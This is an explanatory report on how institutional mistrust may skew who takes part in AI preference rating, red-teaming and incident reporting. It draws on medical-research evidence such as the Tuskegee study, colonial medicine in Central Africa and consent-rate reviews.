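# Institutional Mistrust and Unequal Participation in AI Feedback and Oversight

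## How people take part in AI feedback and oversight, and where mistrust can matter

AI developers and regulators depend on other people to tell them how AI systems behave. These people compare a chatbot's answers, try to make a model fail, or report that a system has hurt someone. Some are paid and others volunteer, and almost all are free to decline. If people who mistrust companies and governments decline more often than others, developers and regulators will hear too little from them.

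Whether this happens in AI is hard to check, because developers publish little about who takes part. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the ways developers gather outside input and found that the people who rate answers are typically crowd-workers or contractors. Most of the documentation gave no further detail on recruitment or demographics. Much of the evidence on mistrust therefore comes from medicine, policing and consumer protection, where researchers have had longer to study who stays away.

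### Three channels

The first channel is preference data: records of which of two or more answers a person judged better. An annotator, meaning someone hired or invited to rate, compare or label model outputs, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, each answer *x* gets a score *r(x)*, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

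P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the reward model's scores until they fit people's choices. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators don't see most of the answers their choices shape, because the reward model extrapolates from the pairs they did see.

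Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026). Developers also use AI models instead of people to judge answers. Academic work finds that these synthetic preferences perform about as well as human ones, Lambert writes, yet the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and outsiders do not know what mix of human and synthetic data they use.

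In red-teaming, by contrast, testers try to make the model misbehave, for instance by writing prompts meant to draw out dangerous instructions, private data or abuse. They record what worked, and the developer uses the record to retrain the model or block similar attacks. Testers may be staff, outside specialists, crowd-workers or members of the public. What they look for depends partly on their knowledge and personal experience.

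In an incident report, someone states that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. They can send it to the developer through a form or button in the product, to a regulator with authority over that kind of product, or to a public database, whose editors may also add cases from the news. Unlike ratings, which developers ask for, a report usually starts with the person who was harmed, who has to find out where to send it and decide that sending it is worthwhile and safe.

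### Mistrust and the other reasons people stay away

Institutional mistrust is the belief that an institution will act against one's interests. *Designing with Medical Mistrust* (Baseman, Huda and Arriaga, 2026) defines medical mistrust in nearly the same words and stresses that it is more than an absence of trust. For example, someone who has never thought about an AI company neither trusts nor mistrusts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* also distinguishes mistrust from choosing not to rely on someone, which a person may do simply because a colleague is busy.

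People can mistrust an institution and still trust the people who work there. Shukla, Schilt-Solberg and Gibson-Scipio (2025), in *Medical Mistrust*, analysed 95 articles and separated suspicion of individual clinicians from suspicion of hospitals, insurers and drug companies. Similarly, an annotator might like the project manager who phones her but still think the company will misuse what she writes. Some scholars distinguish "mistrust" from "distrust", but they do so in different ways. Dabiri, Raman and colleagues (2025) note in *Racial Climate on Willingness to Participate in Clinical Research* that researchers often use the words interchangeably.

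A gap in participation is not enough to show mistrust, because people also stay away when they have no computer, work two jobs, read the task's language poorly, find the pay too low, or have never heard of the project. A literature review of Black participation in substance-use trials, in *Innovative Development of Research Engagement Manual*, lists mistrust alongside inconvenient times and locations, transport, incentives and poor communication.

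Researchers disagree about how much of the gap in participation is due to mistrust. A review of dementia-prevention research, *Barriers and facilitators to recruitment, engagement, and retention of underrepresented populations*, found mistrust among the barriers that studies report most often. But the number of studies that mention a barrier is a poor guide to how many people it keeps away. *Barriers and facilitators to Parkinson's disease research participation amongst underrepresented groups* argues that the role of distrust may be exaggerated, because Black and Asian people in its sample reported moderate trust in medical research. This warning is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited because the researchers measured trust after a workshop, among people who had agreed to attend.

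Willingness to take part also seems to depend on what people are asked to do. Dabiri and colleagues cite a review of 20 health studies covering 70,000 people, in which Black and Hispanic people were about as willing as white people to join clinical trials. They also cite a study in which Black participants agreed less often to measurements such as blood and saliva samples, and mistrust of research was the most common reason given for declining. If AI work follows the same pattern, mistrust might strongly affect who agrees to share a year of private chats but have little effect on who agrees to compare two poems.

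### Declining can be reasonable

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the person or body one might trust. Either can exist without the other. The philosopher Onora O'Neill therefore argues in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that the aim should be more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else.

Baseman and colleagues call medical mistrust a rational and protective response to injustice. They were designing a tool for people with diabetes to monitor their own foot ulcers. There is evidence that the best image-recognition models for such ulcers work less well on people of colour, so a Black patient has reason to be wary of the tool. In *'Hell No!'*, a British interview study, one participant turned down a trial of a pill meant to make autistic people more sociable because it did not seem safe. A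 mother refused research because she did not trust a service that could report her to social services. Neither refusal was due to travel costs or a lack of information.

Kuhlemeier, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Development and psychometric validation of a multidimensional institutional trustworthiness scale*, argue that a focus on trustworthiness puts the responsibility on the institution. If an institution tried to close a gap in participation by raising trust without changing its conduct, it might fill the dataset, but only by persuading people to accept a risk they had good reason to refuse. A refusal leaves the same gap in the data whether or not it is well founded.

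### Where a person can be lost

Survey researchers use the Total Survey Error framework to classify the ways in which answers fail to represent a population. *balance* (2023), which describes software for correcting skewed samples, sets out the errors of coverage, sampling, nonresponse and measurement. *TED-On* (2019), which adapts the framework to data from online platforms, also includes errors that arise when researchers code and clean the answers. The framework fits AI feedback with small changes.

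Ruth, a hypothetical annotator, is a 58-year-old home-care aide. Some years ago a state agency stopped her benefits after a computer system wrongly flagged her for fraud, and it took her five months to get them back.

**Recruitment.** Suppose a data company recruits annotators through an online work platform. Ruth has no account because the platform requires a photograph of her driving licence and she will not send one. Her neighbour has no account because she owns only an old phone. Neither woman appears in the company's records, so the company cannot use them to distinguish people who refused to join from people who were unable to. Similarly, *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) notes that studies recruiting AI users exclude people who do not use AI.

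Even if Ruth signs up, she may not be invited to take part, because many projects test applicants first. *EgoNormia* (2025), a benchmark of how well models understand social norms, screened 350 annotators and invited only the 33% who passed. Ruth might fail such a test because she took it on her phone between clients. Mistrust has little to do with that, but it could matter if it led her to leave most of her profile blank and the company filters applicants by profile.

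**Agreeing.** Ruth gets an invitation that names the AI company and says it will train models on her answers. She closes it. Researchers can rarely study this decision because they know nothing about the people who decline. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) surveyed crowd-workers about their attitudes to AI and a week later invited the same people to a seemingly unrelated annotation task. Fewer took part than expected, so the researchers filled the remaining places with workers who had not taken the survey. Recording attitudes before sending the invitation lets researchers compare the people who take part with those who don't.

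**Answering candidly.** Suppose Ruth needs the money and accepts. She sees two answers to a question about stopped benefits. One suggests phoning the agency to explain. The other says to appeal in writing, keep copies and find a legal-aid lawyer. She knows from experience that the second is better, but she suspects that the company watches for troublemakers, so she picks the first. Survey researchers call this social desirability bias. The loss of her real judgment is hard to detect because Ruth will still appear as represented in any table of annotators' ages and backgrounds.

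**Having the answer counted.** Suppose instead that Ruth picks the legal-aid answer and two other annotators pick the phone call. If the project settles disagreements by majority vote, her answer is discarded. Projects can instead keep the full spread of answers, and *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how researchers report annotation, has a category for those that do. Quality checks can also exclude people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a large multi-country preference dataset and reports dropping more than 350 annotators who failed several checks, including attention tests. The project also asked for written reasons for 28% of the choices in the main phase. Such checks catch careless work, but they may also remove a careful worker who thinks the question is a trap.

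*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that official participation exercises favour what institutions can document, such as attendance counts and coded comments, and so exclude refusals and calls not to deploy a system. For example, if Ruth wrote in the comment box that no computer should decide anyone's benefits, a form built to collect suggestions for improvement would have no code for her answer.

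People who are mistrustful still appear in some kinds of AI data. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) describes the "reluctant data contributor", who would withdraw her data from training sets if she knew about them and had the choice. Ruth's old posts in a carers' forum may already be in a model's training data. Ratings, red-teaming and first-hand reports of harm, however, require her to take part deliberately.

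### The two links

Mistrust like Ruth's distorts AI data only if it lowers participation or candour, and if the people who are missing judge or experience AI differently from those who take part.

Either link can fail. If mistrustful people rate answers as others do, their absence makes the dataset smaller but doesn't change the average. If they rate differently but take part as often and speak as freely as others, their views aren't missing from the data. The second link also depends on the task. Ruth probably judges recipes much as other people do, but she probably judges advice about a benefits agency differently. A developer who replaced her with another 58-year-old care worker who trusts the agency would match her demographic profile but lose what she knows. For incident reports, experience matters more than taste. If mistrustful people meet more harm and report less of it, the record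 will show the least harm where the most occurs.

Different kinds of evidence support different links. A natural experiment estimates a cause's effect using an event that researchers did not control, such as the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld syphilis treatment from Black men. If people with more reason to feel betrayed then changed their behaviour more than others did, that is good evidence for the first link. But this evidence is about doctors, so applying it to AI companies requires an argument by analogy. It also doesn't show what the people who don't take part would have thought of a chatbot.

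Records of consent, emergency calls and complaints show what people did, which is better evidence than what they say they would do, but the records seldom show why. A low number of complaints could mean little harm or little reporting, so the analyst needs a separate measure of harm.

Surveys are useful for studying both links because researchers can ask about motives, and can ask the same person about mistrust and AI. But mistrustful people may skip the survey too. Kuhlemeier and colleagues invited 175 people with ties to a medical centre to complete a questionnaire that included items on the centre's trustworthiness, and 85 replied. Baseman and colleagues dropped a standard mistrust questionnaire at one of their two sites after a resident who helped run the study found its language insensitive. Dabiri and colleagues used a Florida registry whose health workers approach people in places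 like laundromats and grocery stores, which should reach some who would ignore an email. They found that more fatal police shootings in a county were associated with less willingness among Black adults, compared with white adults, to join studies involving medicines, genetic samples or medical equipment. But the study measured stated willingness, and counties with more shootings differ in many other ways.

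In theoretical work, researchers take the two links as given and calculate how far they would shift an average or a reward model. These calculations can show that a wide participation gap does little damage in one case and a narrow gap does a lot in another, but not which case is real.

Trials come closest to directly testing whether mistrust keeps people from taking part. Researchers randomly assign a trust-building measure and count who participates. If participation rises, the measure worked, but if it also included payment or home visits, money or convenience may explain the increase rather than trust. Counting participants tests only the first link, between trust and participation. To test the second, between who participates and what feedback is collected, a trial would also have to compare the newcomers' ratings with those of the people who would have taken part anyway.

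## Natural experiments: what people did after medical abuse was revealed

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began following 399 poor Black men with syphilis and 201 without it (Gainty, 2024) around Tuskegee, in Macon County, Alabama, to observe how the disease progressed without treatment. Staff told the men they had "bad blood", a common name at the time for many ailments, and most of them thought they were being treated. Instead, staff drew blood, performed painful spinal taps and waited to carry out autopsies. In return the men received hot meals, physical examinations and burial money. Penicillin became the standard treatment in the mid-1940s, but the study's doctors withheld it and discouraged the men from consulting anyone else.

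The Tuskegee syphilis study stopped in 1972, after Jean Heller of the Associated Press exposed it. By then most of the victims had died, and dozens of wives and children had caught the disease. White (2020), in *More on the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis*, corrects parts of the usual account. Some of the men did get treatment, including penicillin. The federal agency that ran the study also had help from state and county health authorities and from Black-run institutions, including the Tuskegee Institute and two hospitals. People who felt betrayed therefore had reason to suspect their local hospital as well as the federal government.

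Commentators have long blamed the study for Black Americans' wariness of doctors and medical research. The claim is hard to test because Black Americans had many other reasons for mistrust before and after 1972.

### Using distance from Tuskegee

*Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (Alsan and Wanamaker, 2018) starts from the idea that people react more strongly to news about someone like themselves. The Tuskegee victims were older Black men in rural Alabama, so any change in behaviour the news caused should have been largest among older Black men who lived near Tuskegee.

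They therefore made three comparisons at once, a method called difference-in-difference-in-differences. In an invented example, older Black men near Tuskegee saw a doctor five times a year before 1972 and four times a year afterwards, while older white men nearby stayed at five, so the gap grew by 1 visit. In the same example, Black men in Chicago went from 5 visits to 4.7 and white men there stayed at five, so the gap grew by 0.3. The estimate is 1 minus 0.3, or 0.7 visits. Comparing Black men with white men in the same place removes the effect of anything that affected all men there, such as a new clinic, and subtracting the change in Chicago removes the effect of anything that affected Black men across the country.

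The real analysis uses every distance rather than two cities:

Y = β(P × post × black male) + γ(P × black male) + group-by-year effects + place-by-year effects + controls + error

Y is the outcome, such as doctor visits, P is closeness to Macon County, and "post" equals 1 after the disclosure and 0 before. γ measures any link between closeness and Black men's outcomes that existed before the disclosure, and β measures how that link changed after 1972. Alsan and Wanamaker ran the analysis once with white men as the comparison group and once with Black women.

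In an appendix, Alsan and Wanamaker (2017) also modelled why some people would react more than others. Each person is unsure whether the medical system is good, meaning that a share *q* of doctors are trustworthy, or bad, meaning that only 1 − *q* are. If someone gives the good system a probability π, bad news lowers it to:

π(1 − q) / [π(1 − q) + (1 − π)q]

With *q* = 0.8, the bad news lowers a man's belief that a doctor is trustworthy from 0.70 to 0.37. If seeing a trustworthy doctor is worth 1 to him and the burden of a visit is 0.5, he goes only when his belief is above 0.5, so he stops going. Another man starts with the same belief, but a good experience with army doctors when he was young raises it to 0.90. The bad news only brings it back to 0.70, so he keeps going. The model therefore predicts larger reactions among people who had little earlier contact with doctors, and smaller ones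 among veterans and among women, most of whom had given birth in hospital.

### What older Black men did after 1972

Before the disclosure, Black Americans' use of medical care was rising fast. Between 1963–64 and 1967–68, the share of Black men aged 45 to 74 who had contact with a medical professional during the year rose from 54% to 64%. The gap in death rates between older Black and white men was also narrowing. That gap began to widen in the early 1970s, while the gap between Black and white women did not.

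Alsan and Wanamaker (2016, working paper) studied doctor visits using a national household health survey covering 1969 to 1977. They report effects per standard deviation of distance from Tuskegee, which is about 680 km in this survey, roughly the distance from Tuskegee to Louisville, Kentucky. For each standard deviation closer to Tuskegee, older Black men made 1.29 fewer visits a year after the disclosure relative to white men, and 0.97 fewer relative to Black women. This was a fall of 20–30% from their average before the disclosure. These men were also less likely to enter hospital but spent more nights there, which would make sense if they were putting off care until they were sicker.

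The reaction was larger among men with less education and lower incomes, who had more in common with the victims. It was also larger among Black men who had not served in the military, as the model predicts. Dentist visits did not fall and may have risen slightly.

The evidence on mistrust itself is weaker because the General Social Survey, a long-running US opinion survey, first included a question about trust in doctors in 1998. Without answers from before the 1972 disclosure, the survey can't show whether the disclosure increased mistrust. In 1998, living one standard deviation closer to Tuskegee was associated with a 9-percentage-point higher probability of mistrusting doctors among Black men relative to white men, and 12 points relative to Black women. Alsan and Wanamaker controlled for general mistrust of other people, so the association doesn't just reflect lower general trust near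 Tuskegee.

Deaths from chronic diseases such as heart disease and cancer rose by roughly 5% to 9% among older Black men per standard deviation of closeness, depending on the comparison group. Based on such estimates, the 2016 working paper calculates that the disclosure cut Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.4 years. The 2018 journal article puts the loss at up to 1.5 years. Both equate it to about 35% of the life expectancy gap between Black and white men in 1980, and the article adds that it was 25% of the gap between Black men and Black women. The working paper gives the gap with white men as 3.94 years, so 1.4 years is about 35% of it, but 1.5 years would be 38%. This discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate.

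A larger issue is that the design detects only differences by distance. If the news also discouraged Black men in Seattle, the farthest corner of the country, from seeking care, the method would count that effect as part of a national trend and remove it, like the 0.3 visits in Chicago. Estimating the total number of lost years from this pattern therefore requires an assumption about how the most distant men reacted.

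The Public Health Service, which ran the Tuskegee study, also sponsored the household health survey, although Census Bureau staff did the interviews. Alsan and Wanamaker point out that the most mistrustful men may have refused to answer. If so, visits probably fell by more than the survey data show.

### What else could explain the pattern

Distance from Tuskegee identifies the effect of the news only if nothing else around 1972 harmed older Black men more the closer they lived to Macon County without also harming Black women and white men in the same places.

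Hospitals in the South had desegregated by the summer of 1966, Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, were growing, and new community health centres were opening. These changes mostly made care easier to get, for Black women as well as men, so they are unlikely to explain the results for Black men. Changes in employment are a more plausible explanation. Annual unemployment figures by race and sex covered only 11 states, so Alsan and Wanamaker used 1970 census figures multiplied by a time trend as a control. This changed their results little, but a smooth trend can't capture a sudden shock, such as layoffs in the recession that began in late 1973.

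The data offer only limited evidence on whether the pattern was absent before 1972. The visit data contain only three earlier years, and in 1969 the link with distance already differed from the one in 1972. The main mortality data begin in 1968 and show no trend across the two two-year periods before the disclosure. The 2017 appendix describes a longer mortality series, but for the years before 1968 Alsan and Wanamaker had to interpolate the size of the Black population from the 1960 census.

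They also repeated the analysis with other places in place of Tuskegee. For doctor visits, the effect was larger for Tuskegee than for 92% of the alternatives. For chronic mortality, the figure was 92% when the comparison group was white men and 98% when it was Black women. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but the test can't distinguish Tuskegee from a town 100 km away, because distances from the two are nearly the same everywhere else. When they limited the analysis to the South, the estimated fall in visits was about as large but no longer statistically significant, while the mortality results persisted.

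Alsan and Wanamaker left Los Angeles and San Francisco out of the main analysis because distance did not seem to work well as a measure there. This choice is harder to defend, since most Black residents of the West lived in those two cities, and excluding places because they don't fit a theory makes the theory look better than it is. Another test included both cities and used the share of an area's Black migrants who had come from Alabama instead of distance, and its results were in the same direction.

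In The Incidental Economist's *Trust in doctors, care seeking, and men's health*, Bill Gardner was surprised that only men seemed to react, since Black women also knew about Tuskegee. Alsan and Wanamaker reply partly with the belief model and partly with polls showing that the 1991 police beating of Rodney King shifted Black men's views of the police more than Black women's. A simpler possibility is that Black women reacted about equally everywhere, which the study's design would not detect.

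The most serious challenge came later, from the economist Robert Kaestner. In *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, Kaestner (2024) re-examines the theory and the data and concludes that the theoretical assumptions lack support, the statistical methods are faulty, and there is no credible evidence that the Tuskegee study raised Black men's mortality. Econ Journal Watch (2024), which published the critique, invited Alsan and Wanamaker to respond. The county mortality data they used are public, but an agreement with the National Center for Health Statistics prevents Kaestner from sharing the data behind his reanalysis.

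Kaestner's conclusion is about deaths, which depend on much more than whether a man trusts doctors. The fall in medical visits matters more for participation. The disclosure plausibly caused some of that fall, given who reacted and that dental visits did not fall similarly. But the short record before 1972 and the weaker result within the South leave real doubt about how much.

### Abuse elsewhere

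If Tuskegee were the only case, an unrelated change in Alabama might explain all the results. Economists have studied two others, in places with different histories and institutions.

Between 1921 and 1956, French colonial governments in Central Africa sent medical teams to fight sleeping sickness. The teams forced villagers to undergo examinations and injections of drugs that had severe, sometimes fatal, side effects. *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) uses 30 years of digitised archival records to map the teams' visits in five countries and compare areas by how many visits they had. Areas with more visits have lower vaccination rates today, and people there are less willing to consent to a blood test.

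Villagers knew about this abuse because they had lived through it, whereas a journalist had to reveal the Tuskegee study. The abuse ended more than half a century before the paper about it was published, so many of the people now refusing tests were not born when the teams came. They may have learned their mistrust from relatives or neighbours.

The colonial teams chose villages where they expected sleeping sickness, and those places may have differed in wealth or clinic quality. Such differences could lower vaccination without any mistrust, although a poor clinic is a less obvious reason to refuse a free test. In an earlier version of the paper, Lowes and Montero (2018) also found that the mistrust was specific to medicine, whereas poverty or general suspicion should produce mistrust elsewhere too. The published paper also reports that World Bank health projects have been less successful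 in areas with more exposure, so the harm may go beyond individual refusals.

In July 2011 the public learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign in Pakistan as cover in its hunt for Osama bin Laden. The Taliban had been campaigning against vaccines since the early 2000s. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann explain in a brief for the Cato Institute that the news made the Taliban's claims more believable, because Pakistani doctors really had taken part in espionage.

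Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust*, compared children born before and after the disclosure, in districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties. They expected parents in districts with more support to be more receptive to the Taliban's message. Vaccination rates there fell by 23% to 39% relative to districts with less support. Their earlier discussion paper reports a decline of 12% to 20% per standard deviation of support for Islamist parties, which is a different measure, so the two ranges do not contradict each other. According to SciTechDaily, the decline was larger for girls than for boys.

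This is strong evidence that news of a deception can change what parents do within a few years. But it can't separate the effect of the deception from that of the propaganda that followed. The same news might have had less effect in a country where nobody was organising against vaccines. If threats also kept vaccinators away from Islamist districts, some children went unvaccinated because nobody came rather than because their parents refused.

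### From health care to AI feedback

The three studies have different weaknesses, and no single event in Alabama or Pakistan could explain all of their results. Together they make it likely that mistreatment can lead people to deal less with the kind of institution that mistreated them or people like them. They provide much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

These studies also mostly measure whether people accept care for themselves or their children, such as check-ups and vaccines. Someone who declines to rate a chatbot's answers is instead refusing a request for help. The closest parallel is the blood test in Central Africa. *Mistrust in Medicine*, in an early draft (Lowes and Montero, 2016), measures consent to the test in the Demographic and Health Surveys, household surveys that collect data for researchers and governments, so people who refused the test were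 also withholding data. Even so, giving blood is more intrusive than comparing two answers on a screen. None of these studies counts who enrols in research, and consent rates by race are more direct evidence of that.

The difference in stakes could make mistrust's effect on participation larger or smaller than it is in medicine. Ruth, the home-care aide who lost her benefits to a false fraud flag, gives up only a small payment if she declines an invitation to rate answers, while an older man who avoids doctors risks his life. If mistrust can keep people from medical care they badly need, it might easily keep them from an optional task. But Ruth may also see little danger in the task and accept it for the money, even if she mistrusts the company.

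Her response also depends on whether she sees the company as the same kind of institution as the one that harmed her. Black men near Tuskegee did not stop going to the dentist, and in Central Africa mistrust did not spread beyond medicine. If her mistrust is that narrow, a state agency's mistake might stop her from testing benefits software for the state but not from rating recipes for an AI developer. The effect would be broader if she blamed computers for what happened, or if the invitation said that government agencies would use the model.

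## Consent and response records: what people do when they are asked

If past abuse has made Black Americans less willing to join medical research, we would expect them to decline invitations more often than white Americans do. Researchers can check this by comparing consent rates, the number of people in each group who agreed to join a study divided by the number invited. In *Are Racial and Ethnic Minorities Less Willing to Participate in Health Research?*, Wendler, Kington and colleagues (2005) searched for every published health study that reported consent rates by race or ethnicity. They found 20 studies, which covered more than 70,000 people's decisions. Almost all were mainly American. Dabiri and colleagues cite this review.

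| Studies | Minority group | Minority consent rate | White consent rate | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 interview surveys | Black | 82.2% | 83.5% | 0.92 (0.84–1.02) |
| 3 interview surveys | Hispanic | 86.1% | 83.5% | 1.37 (0.94–1.98) |
| 10 clinical trials | Black | 45.3% | 41.8% | 1.06 (0.78–1.45) |
| 10 clinical trials | Hispanic | 55.9% | 41.8% | 1.33 (1.08–1.65) |
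| 7 surgical trials | All minorities | 65.8% | 47.8% | 1.26 (0.89–1.77) |

An odds ratio above 1 means the minority group was more likely to agree than white people were. If the interval includes 1, chance could explain the difference. The odds ratios are a better guide than the percentages because they compare people invited to the same study.

A newer review of cancer trials, *When Offered to Participate* (Unger, Hershman and colleagues, 2020), reached a similar result. It pooled 35 US studies in which 9,759 patients were offered a place in a trial, and 55% accepted. In the 13 studies with figures for both groups, 58.4% of Black patients and 55.1% of white patients accepted (odds ratio 1.01, 0.90–1.13). Among patients who turned down a treatment trial and gave a reason, about a quarter wanted a different treatment or to choose their own, while only 6.6% disliked the idea of taking part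 in an experiment.

These results are the best evidence against the idea that Black Americans are missing from medical research mainly because they refuse to join. Both teams conclude that researchers should improve access to studies rather than try to change patients' attitudes.

### Who gets an invitation

Some of the trials in Wendler and colleagues' review invited hardly any minority patients. One trial, which compared surgery with medication for angina (chest pain caused by heart disease), invited 2,095 people, of whom 30 belonged to a minority group. Wendler and colleagues estimate that the number should have been about 356, based on the US population at the time. Another heart trial invited 3,832 white patients and 16 minority patients.

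Wendler and colleagues add that minority patients in these two trials were significantly more willing to join than white patients. But 13 of 30 minority patients consented in one trial (43.3%) and 10 of 16 in the other (62.5%), and these numbers are too small to support that claim.

Most cancer patients of any race never get the chance to refuse a clinical trial. In an earlier analysis, Unger found that 55.6% had no trial available and another 21.5% were ineligible for the available trial.

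Hospitals sometimes keep logs that show who was eligible, whom staff approached and who agreed. *Racial and Ethnic Disparity in Approach for Pediatric Intensive Care Unit Research* (Mayer, Brajcich and colleagues, 2024) uses ten years of such logs from a Philadelphia children's hospital, covering 3,154 eligible patients. Staff approached 79% of white families and 70% of Black families. Of those approached, 66% of white families and 58% of Black families consented. Both gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for the child's age, illness severity and other factors.

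Mayer and colleagues estimate that about half of the gap in consent between Black and white families arose because staff approached Black families less often, but the estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 12% to 90%. Staff approached Hispanic families even less often, yet 69% of those they approached agreed, so reluctance can't explain why so few were asked. Staff often recorded Black and Hispanic families as unavailable, which could mean that a parent was at work or was avoiding the staff.

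The invitation gap does not appear in every study. *Demographic and Health Behavior Factors Associated With Clinical Trial Invitation and Participation* (Williams, Senft Everson and colleagues, 2021) describes a national postal survey in which Black adults were more likely than comparable white adults to report being invited to a trial. Among those invited, Black respondents were less likely to report joining (30 of 87, compared with 123 of 230 white respondents). These numbers are small and depend on people's memories, and only 37% of those who received the survey answered it.

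### What the averages hide

Large consent gaps in opposite directions can average out to nearly zero. In Wendler and colleagues' review, minority patients were more willing to join some studies and white patients were more willing to join others, and these differences were larger than chance would explain.

Later studies vary in the same way. In *The AlzMatch Pilot Study*, which collected blood samples for Alzheimer's research, 37% of people from under-represented racial and ethnic groups consented and 40% of others did. *Engagement and Retention in Precision Public Health* describes two trials that used genetic information to encourage healthier behaviour, in which Black patients were 19% less likely than white patients to consent. The widest gaps come from small patient surveys. In *Disparities in awareness of and willingness to participate in cancer clinical trials*, 10 of 59 Black cancer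 survivors who remembered being offered a trial said they had accepted, compared with 15 of 26 white survivors.

Some of this variation may depend on who asks. *Demographic and Socioeconomic Factors in Prospective Retina-Focused Clinical Trial Screening and Enrollment* found no significant racial difference between patients who joined eye-disease trials and those who declined. This may be because the patients' own doctors had usually recommended the trial. In Philadelphia, by contrast, researchers had little time to get to know families whose children were critically ill.

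The studies that report consent by race may also be unusual. To check their search, Wendler and colleagues went through 422 articles on trials, including a year's output from four leading medical journals, and found only one that gave consent rates by race. Researchers who record refusals by race may take more care over recruiting minorities, which would make the published record look better than ordinary practice.

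Another limitation is that many refusals happen before researchers start counting. About 14,000 of the 70,000 people in the review had been invited to trials, so most of the rest were in the three government surveys. In one of these, a household interview survey, the researchers could calculate response rates only for adults whose race an interviewer had already recorded, so a person who never opened the door was not counted as a refusal. Similarly, patients invited to a trial at a clinic had already chosen to go there, and may trust doctors more than people who stayed at home do.

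### Fear, knowledge of Tuskegee and willingness

Race is a poor measure of mistrust, so equal consent rates across racial groups don't show that mistrust has no effect. *The Tuskegee Legacy Project* (2006), part of a series of surveys led by the epidemiologist Ralph Katz, asked separately about fear of research and willingness to take part. It surveyed 1,133 adults in four US cities, including Tuskegee (Claudio, 2007, *Environmental Justice*). Black respondents were 1.8 times as likely as white respondents to have a higher score on a scale of fear about being a "guinea pig", but they were just as willing to take part. Only about 30% of all respondents said they were willing, so reluctance was common in every group.

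Black patients are not the only ones who fear being experimented on. *Patient and Caregiver Reported Barriers to Cancer Clinical Trial Participation* found this fear in about half of the studies it reviewed, with no consistent racial pattern. In one study, white patients gave it as a reason for refusing to take part more often than Black patients did.

Knowing about the Tuskegee syphilis study didn't seem to make people less willing to take part in research. Katz, Green and colleagues (*The legacy of the Tuskegee Syphilis Study*, 2008) surveyed 826 Black and white adults and found no link between willingness and either awareness or detailed knowledge of the study. In another analysis, Katz, Kegeles and colleagues (*Awareness of the Tuskegee Syphilis Study and the US Presidential Apology*, 2008) found that Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to be willing despite having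 heard of the study (odds ratio 2.9). The researchers suggest that the news shocked white people more because it contradicted what they expected of doctors.

Many people also knew little about the Tuskegee syphilis study. In a telephone survey of 1,162 adults, *Identifying the Tuskegee Syphilis Study* (Katz, Jean-Charles and colleagues, 2009) found that only 11.5% of Black respondents could identify the study when asked to recall a research abuse. When the interviewer named it, 37.1% could describe it, though some repeated myths, such as that the researchers had given people syphilis.

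Katz, Jean-Charles and colleagues go too far in concluding that Tuskegee is clearly not the cause of problems in recruiting minorities. A woman can learn from her grandmother to be careful around hospitals without ever hearing of Tuskegee. Katz, Green and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the wider influence of history on willingness to take part. Response rates in the telephone survey were also only 44% to 52%, so it may have missed the most suspicious people.

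Asking people directly whether Tuskegee matters gives a different impression. Antoine-LaVigne, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Trust and Biomedical Research Engagement of Minority and Under-Represented Communities in Mississippi*, surveyed 146 people, nearly all Black, and more than half said the Tuskegee study was important when they considered taking part in research. But the question was leading, and the researchers recruited largely by word of mouth and had no comparison group.

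What people say they will do can differ from what they do, in either direction. In the Florida registry that Dabiri and colleagues used, 58.4% of Black people and 64.7% of white people said they would join a study that required taking medicine. Wendler and colleagues found no such gap in actual decisions about clinical trials.

### Trust and answering surveys

Rating AI answers is more like answering a survey than joining a clinical trial, because raters and survey respondents give opinions and are not offered medical treatment. Dutwin, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychological and Personality-Based Underpinnings of Survey Nonresponse*, studied 5,818 members of AmeriSpeak, a US panel whose members regularly receive survey invitations. They compared each member's scores on 20 psychological scales with the share of recent invitations the member had accepted.

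Participation was 2% lower for each one-point drop in trust on a six-point scale. The link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, sex, education, race and region. Authoritarian attitudes predicted nonresponse more strongly than low trust did. People who felt they had little political control took part slightly more often than others. People who feel ignored by the government may see a survey as a chance to be heard.

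However, most of the people who might have refused were already missing from the panel. Only about 20% of those invited to join AmeriSpeak did, and some had since left. About 9% of everyone originally invited completed the psychological questionnaire, so the results are weak evidence about people who avoid surveys altogether.

Trust may matter more when researchers ask for something sensitive. *Trust, Concerns and Attitudes* examined a European survey of people aged 50 and over. Respondents who trusted scientific institutions more were less likely to withhold information about their income or to refuse permission for researchers to link their answers to other records.

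Over longer periods, trust and response rates have fallen together. *Do People Trust Enough to Respond to Surveys?* (Das and Forrester, 2025) compared response rates in 13 US surveys with national levels of trust, and found higher response rates in years with more trust in government, business, banks and other people. The link was generally weaker for health surveys. But any two things that decline over the same decades will appear related, and caller ID and mobile phones were also making people harder to reach. Dutwin and colleagues found that panel members with more social capital, meaning stronger ties to other people, took part less often, which is the opposite of what the theory behind Das and Forrester's work predicts.

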